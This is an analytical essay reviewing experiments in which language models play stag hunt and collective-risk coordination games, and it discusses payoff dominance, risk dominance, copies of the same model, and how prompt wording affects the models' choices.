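Copies may receive different prompts. Suppose a model hunts stag under 60 per cent of possible wordings and hare under the rest. In the 4-3-0 game, two copies that always see the same wording average a payoff of 3.6 each. If each sees its own randomly chosen wording, they average 2.64, less than the 3 they would get by always hunting hare. Even a label such as "player 1" or "player 2" makes the inputs different, though it may not change the choice.

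Random sampling can have the same effect, since language models usually pick each word partly at random. Two copies given the same prompt can even apply different decision theories. In Kundu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, Claude Haiku 4.5 received the same prompt several times, each time with a stated similarity score of 80 per cent. In one response it defected, reasoning that both players would recognise defection as dominant. In another it cooperated, having calculated an expected payoff of 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting.

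An agent may also not know whether its partner is a copy. If the partner is an exact copy with probability w and otherwise a stranger who hunts stag half the time, w replaces c and must be at least 1/2. A partner could claim to be a copy, but Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate deployed agents by faking signals of similarity.

Being identical doesn't help copies coordinate on stag if they share a bias towards hare. Two copies of a model that training has made very cautious would both hunt hare every time and get 3 each, even though they would get a perfect score on a similarity test. If a model that hunts stag replaced one of them, it would get 0. But a developer who controls the model can change both copies with one update, so neither has to hunt stag alone.

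## What language models choose in stag hunts

A language model that chooses stag may be following payoff dominance, but we can tell only when hare is risk-dominant. If stag is also risk-dominant, the choice fits both principles. We therefore need to know an experiment's payoffs to interpret its results, and several published designs can't separate the two principles.

The stag hunt in Kundu and colleagues' study of similar agents can distinguish payoff dominance from risk dominance, because stag is payoff-dominant and hare is risk-dominant. The models often hunted stag, even without a similarity score. Other experiments used larger groups, more rounds or messages, and each of these changes what risk dominance selects.

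### Groups of up to five

Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, had groups of two, three or five copies of the same model play a stag hunt for up to four rounds. The seven models were DeepSeek V3.2, ERNIE 5.0, GLM-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. An agent that hunted hare always got 2. An agent that hunted stag got 4 if enough agents did the same and 0 otherwise, and the number needed ranged from one to the whole group.

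The table applies the four selection criteria for larger groups to three versions of this game. The third column shows how likely each other agent must be to hunt stag for stag to be as good a choice as hare, if the agents choose independently.

| Agents | Stag hunters needed | Lowest probability | What the criteria select |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 | Neither |
| 5 | 3 | 0.39 | Stag on three criteria, a tie on the fourth |
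| 5 | 5 | 0.84 | Hare on three criteria, a tie on the fourth |

In the second version, a stag hunter needs at least two of the other four to hunt stag. If every number of other stag hunters from zero to four is equally likely, the chance of this is 3/5 and stag has an expected payoff of 2.4. If each of the others tosses a coin, the chance is 11/16 and the expected payoff is 2.75. Harsanyi and Selten's procedure also starts from the coin-toss belief here. Only comparing deviation losses gives a tie, because an agent that deviates alone from either equilibrium loses 2. Liu and colleagues call hunting hare together the risk-dominant equilibrium whenever at least two stag hunters are needed, but under most criteria it is risk-dominant only when all or nearly all of the group must hunt stag for the hunt to succeed.

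In two-player games without interference, five of the seven models averaged exactly 4, so they always hunted stag. GPT-5 mini averaged 3.64 and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 3.56. These results don't favour either principle, because risk dominance is neutral when both players are needed, and stag is the better action when one stag hunter is enough.

The five-player games tested how the models handled unreliable information. Every group contained between one and four agents whose actions the program reversed. If such an agent chose stag, the program reported to the others that it had chosen hare, had the same model write a justification for that choice, and counted the agent as a hare hunter. The other agents didn't know this was happening.

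When the hunt needed three stag hunters and the program reversed one agent's choice, at least three of the five agents originally chose stag 97 per cent of the time, and the hunt succeeded equally often. When the program reversed four agents' choices, at least three still originally chose stag 78 per cent of the time, but only 12 per cent of hunts succeeded. Most of the fall in successful hunts results directly from the reversals, because if all five agents choose stag and the program reverses four of them, only one stag hunter is left.

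The fall from 97 to 78 per cent is the better measure of how much the models' own choices changed. It is surprisingly small, given how much hunting stag lowered their payoffs. With four agents reversed, the remaining agent's payoff averaged 1.44, while always hunting hare would have given it 2.

Two features of the design encouraged stag hunting. Agents chose one after another and saw the earlier reports from the same round, which removes much of the strategic uncertainty. If two hunters move in turn, the first can hunt stag and expect a rational partner to follow. The prompt also told agents to help the group coordinate on the "best equilibrium", which comes close to telling them to choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

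The two principles select different equilibria in the version that requires all five agents, but the reversals confound the comparison. If all five agents choose stag and the program reverses even one choice, the hunt fails. An agent that then switches to hare may be responding to this failure rather than to the risk in the original payoffs.

Liu and colleagues also compared 2,852 choices with a threshold rule. The rule treats the share of stag reports so far in the round as the probability that another agent hunts stag, and recommends stag if this is high enough. It matched 83 per cent of the choices, and versions that also used earlier rounds matched about 85 per cent. When three of five agents must hunt stag, the match with the basic rule does not show whether models weigh payoffs against beliefs or follow the majority. The rule's threshold in that case is 39 per cent, but an agent sees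 at most four reports before choosing, and no share of four or fewer reports lies between 39 and 50 per cent, so a threshold of 50 per cent would always give the same recommendation.

Groups that mixed different models succeeded in 67 per cent of first rounds, compared with 60 per cent for matched groups of a single model. The sample was small and the difference wasn't statistically significant, so the comparison shows only that sharing a model gave no obvious advantage here.

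### One-word promises

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) used the earlier game with four hunters. The payoff is 10 for a shared stag, which requires all four hunters, and always 3 for a hare. In a single round, two of the selection criteria select stag and two select hare.

In each of five rounds, every agent broadcast one word and then chose an action. The first group consisted of Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3, and all four hunted stag in 77 per cent of rounds. Other groups included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

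Messages seem to matter a great deal in this game. El Mir and colleagues cite a study by Madmoun and Lahlou in which cooperation rose from 0 to 96.7 per cent once agents could send one word. Cooperation among people rose similarly in the Manchester game where hare hunters had no reason to lie.

El Mir and colleagues then replaced one agent with a program that always said "stag" but hunted hare, which made a successful stag hunt impossible. In a milder version, the program broke its promise only half the time. The table shows how often the remaining agents hunted stag.

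| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unreliable agent | 98% | 91% | 85% |
| One agent always hunts hare | 98% | 43% | 38% |
| One agent hunts hare half the time | 97% | 62% | 48% |

When one agent always broke its promise, Mixtral and DeepSeek switched permanently to hare in all 32 of their trials, while Qwen and Llama did so in only 5 of 28. In one trial, Qwen was still hunting stag in round 5 because it took the others' cooperative words as a sign of growing trust. Models that usually switched averaged 2.42 per round, compared with 0.45 for those that usually didn't.

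Qwen and Llama keep hunting stag with a partner who has hunted hare in every round so far. This is weak evidence that they follow payoff dominance, even though stag is the payoff-dominant action. Payoff dominance and risk dominance are criteria for choosing between equilibria, and hunting stag against a known hare hunter isn't part of any equilibrium, so neither criterion is a reason to do it.

GPT-4o sometimes erred in the other direction. In 12 of 27 trials, it hunted hare in the first round, before anyone had broken a promise. In one of these trials, all the messages were some form of "stag", but GPT-4o treated differences in capitalisation as a possible sign of uncertainty and chose the guaranteed payoff of 3.

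When the unreliable agent hunted hare only half the time, the other three lost out by giving up on stag. They would have averaged 5 each if they had always hunted stag, but they averaged 2.37, less than the 3 they could have had from hare. For a hunter who knew how often the unreliable agent cooperated, stag had the higher expected payoff only if each of the other two was more than about 77 per cent likely to hunt it. After the first round, they hunted stag less often than that. The unreliable agent therefore lowered payoffs in large part by making the others rely less on one another.

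### How much the wording matters

In some of these experiments, agents could see only part of the communication; in one arrangement, each agent saw only its two neighbours' words. All four agents hunted stag in 5 per cent of rounds when the prompt described this restriction, and in every round when it mentioned neither the restriction nor the number of players.

El Mir and colleagues conclude that awareness of hidden messages, rather than the missing information itself, caused the failure. But the prompts that described who could see what also included an instruction to consider what unseen players might have said and the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" This question could easily push a model towards the safe action. Even when every agent could see every message, all four hunted stag in 70 per cent of rounds with the prompt that described visibility and in 100 per cent with the prompt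 that did not.

The payoffs were identical in the two conditions, so neither risk dominance nor payoff dominance can explain the difference. Human players also respond to context, as Dal Bó and colleagues found when they surrounded the same stag hunt with different games. But with a swing from 5 to 100 per cent, the result from a single prompt is weak evidence of how a model generally plays stag hunts.

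### What repetition does to the test

*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) included a stag hunt whose payoffs better separate payoff dominance from risk dominance. Two stag hunters get 10 each, and two hare hunters get 5 each. If the players choose differently, the stag hunter gets 1 and the hare hunter gets 8. A player who deviates alone loses 2 at the stag equilibrium and 4 at the hare equilibrium. Hunting stag therefore has the higher expected payoff only if the other player hunts stag with probability above 2/3, so hare is risk-dominant.

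However, the models played this game for ten rounds and knew it. Suppose a player considers two plans. One is to hunt stag until the other player hunts hare and to hunt hare from then on, and the other is to hunt hare throughout. The row player's totals are:

| | Other starts with stag | Other always hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Start with stag** | 100 | 46 |
| **Always hunt hare** | 53 | 50 |

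Hunting stag earns 4 less than hunting hare if the other player hunts hare, but 47 more if the other player hunts stag. Stag is therefore the better choice whenever the probability that the other player hunts stag is above 4/51, or about 0.08. Because this threshold is below one half, hunting stag is risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant, so a model that keeps hunting stag for ten rounds could be following either principle.

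The same thing happens in the four-player hunt if the agents look ahead over all five rounds. An agent who starts with stag and gives up after the first failure gets 50 if the other three use the same plan and 12 if any of them always hunts hare. Always hunting hare yields 15. The stag plan is better if the chance that all three others use it is above 3/38, or about 8 per cent, and all four criteria now select it. (The prompt didn't say how many rounds there would be, so the agents couldn't have made this exact calculation.)

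Zhou and colleagues tested 20 models from 2022 to 2024, including GPT-4o, GPT-4, DeepSeek V2.5 and several sizes of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. Nearly all scored higher than people across a set of cooperation and coordination games that included the stag hunt. The researchers suggest this is because models vary less and stick to stable strategies.

Zhou and colleagues use a scoring method that favors payoff dominance. They measure each player's earnings as a share of the range between the lowest and highest possible payoffs, so a pair that always hunts stag scores 1 and a pair that always hunts hare scores 0.44. They expect rational players to choose the Pareto-efficient equilibrium, which is Harsanyi and Selten's original position. Under Harsanyi's later view, a pair that hunted hare in a single round of this game would be fully rational.

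### Telling a model to be cautious

In *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates*, Justus and Baber (2025) tested whether a short instruction could make models more cautious. They described 15 positions on a small grid to Llama 3.1 and Mixtral 8x22B, giving the distances between two hunters, a stag and the nearest hares. Catching the stag together was worth 5 points and catching a hare was worth 1. The models had to answer "stag" or "hare".

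If a lone stag hunter gets nothing, these payoffs give a threshold of 1/5, so stag is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. (The paper's printed payoff table, which the prompt didn't include, gives the stag hunter 1 and the hare hunter 0 when they choose differently, which would make stag never worse than hare.) The distances complicate this analysis, because a partner standing next to a hare may be less likely to go after the stag.

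Adding "You are risk averse" or "You are risk seeking" moved both larger models in the expected direction. In one example, the model's hunter was two steps from the nearest hare and five from the stag, and the other hunter stood next to the stag. The model answered "stag" without the instruction and "hare" when told to be risk averse.

Ordinary risk aversion can't easily explain that switch. If a hunter's utility is the square root of the points, the threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.45, so the hunter should still choose stag at even odds. The odds are probably better than even when the partner is already beside the stag. Maximin would produce the switch because it selects the guaranteed point however likely the partner is to help. The models may also have taken "risk averse" as a hint that the researchers wanted the answer "hare".

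Either way, the experiment shows that a developer can change a model's choices without changing what it knows about its partner. Two models told to avoid risk may therefore both give up the stag, even if each thinks the other would help catch it.

Justus and Baber note that researchers also increasingly use the stag hunt to study agents trained by reinforcement learning. These agents learn from rewards over many games instead of reading a description of the payoffs.

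### The same payment at every risk

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used the rules of Milinski and colleagues' climate experiment, which make the stakes easy to vary. Six players started with 40 units each and had ten rounds to raise 120 units together, each contributing 0, 2 or 4 units per round. If they fell short, they risked losing whatever they had left. The risk ranged from 0 to 100 per cent.

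In the simplified choice between paying a fair share of 20 and paying nothing, paying is payoff-dominant at any risk above 50 per cent. But at 60 per cent, paying is worthwhile only if the chance that all five others will pay is at least two-thirds, and all four selection criteria still favour paying nothing. A model that followed payoff dominance would start paying at about 50 per cent, while one that followed risk dominance would wait for a higher risk.

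When six copies of the same model played together, every model except Grok 4.20 paid almost the same amount, about a fair share, at every risk level above zero. The table covers 110 games per model, 10 at each of 11 risk levels. Its last column compares the group's average earnings with the best possible result.

| Model | Average paid at zero risk | Groups that reached 120 | Earnings lost |
|---|---|---|---|
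| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 80% |

Paying at zero risk reduces a player's earnings and helps nobody, yet four of the five models did it. There were also large differences that the success rates don't show. Grok's groups always reached the target but lost most of their money by continuing to pay afterwards. Qwen's groups paid steadily for nine rounds, but nearly all their members paid nothing in the last, so the groups fell just short of the target.

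Very strong risk aversion could explain a constant payment at every positive risk, since a player who loses everything ends up with nothing, but it can't explain a payment at zero risk. Huynh and colleagues therefore tried a different prompt, which used neutral wording and told each player that only its own final cash payoff mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5's average payment fell to 0.3 at zero risk but was still 19.8 at 10 per cent risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna paid clearly more at high risk than at low risk, with payments of 7.7 at 10 per cent and 20.1 at 90 per cent.

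In separate questions, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which plan would pay more on average, and they changed their answers as the risk changed. Their payments in the game barely changed, however, so poor arithmetic doesn't fully explain their behavior. We therefore can't assume that a model that explains risk dominance correctly will follow it, or that one that recommends the payoff-dominant outcome does so because it is payoff-dominant.

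The models responded to their partners, but not in the way that would have earned them the most. Huynh and colleagues placed one model with five programs that followed fixed rules. If all five never paid, the target was out of reach, and if all five always paid 4, the group would reach it without the model's help. The best response in both cases was to pay nothing, but no model consistently did so. Models played exactly optimally in 186 of 1,000 games with fixed partners, and in all 186 the optimal total was the fair share they usually paid anyway.

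### One unreliable partner

Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target because nearly every copy paid exactly 2 in each round. When Qwen3-235B replaced one copy, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Exact fair shares leave no margin, so the plan depends on every player, and one missing payment of 2 in the last round can cost everyone their savings.

Groups whose members contributed more than their fair share could succeed despite having the same partner. Copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 often contributed slightly more than a fair share, and Grok contributed much more. But in a stag hunt that requires everyone, one hunter can't make up for another's absence.

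Competition between models could make this worse. Within a group, the player who contributes least earns at least as much as the rest. Huynh and colleagues used their results to simulate populations in which agents tend to adopt the model that earns more. In a population of six, this favoured Qwen3-235B. At a risk of 90 per cent, the resulting groups reached the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent when models were picked at random. In a population of 30, whose members met in changing groups, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did best at moderate and high risk.

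Kube and colleagues (2026) found that people put less effort into a weakest-link game when the other players might use AI. In this game, the lowest effort in the group determines what everyone gains, so extra effort is wasted unless every partner matches it. A small doubt about each partner could therefore be enough to cause the drop in effort.

### Familiar games and imaginary points

Models' training data probably includes many discussions of games like these. Liu and colleagues and El Mir and colleagues named the stag hunt in their prompts, and the standard prompt in the climate game labelled it a collective-risk social dilemma. A model that recognises the name may repeat the outcome favoured in textbooks instead of predicting what its partners will do.

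Zhou and colleagues avoided the game's name by labelling the actions F and J. They also argue that they constructed the payoff tables themselves, so the models can't have memorised the games. But their prisoner's dilemma has payoffs of 50, 40, 25 and 12, the same numbers Dal Bó and Fréchette used in one of their 2011 experiments. Even new numbers wouldn't fully solve the problem, since a model can recognise a game's structure.

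The points also have no value to a model outside the prompt, so the stated goal largely takes the place of the money that motivates people in experiments. Liu and colleagues asked for the best equilibrium for the group, El Mir and colleagues told each agent to maximise its own score, and the standard prompt in the climate game stated no goal. The same model, with the same beliefs, could choose stag under the first instruction and hare under the second.

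The age of the models also limits the evidence. Many models in the message and grid experiments date from 2024, and some in the rationality benchmark are even older. The climate game used much newer models, but mostly small or inexpensive versions. Its results also varied so much between the five companies that an average would not accurately describe any one company's models.

A single simultaneous choice, without messages or a familiar story, avoids most of these difficulties. Researchers could raise the hare's payoff from 1 to 3 in the 4-3-0 game. A model that follows risk dominance would switch to hare as the payoff passed 2, while one that follows payoff dominance would keep choosing stag. Asking the model in a separate conversation what it expects its partner to choose would help show whether a switch came from its beliefs or from caution.
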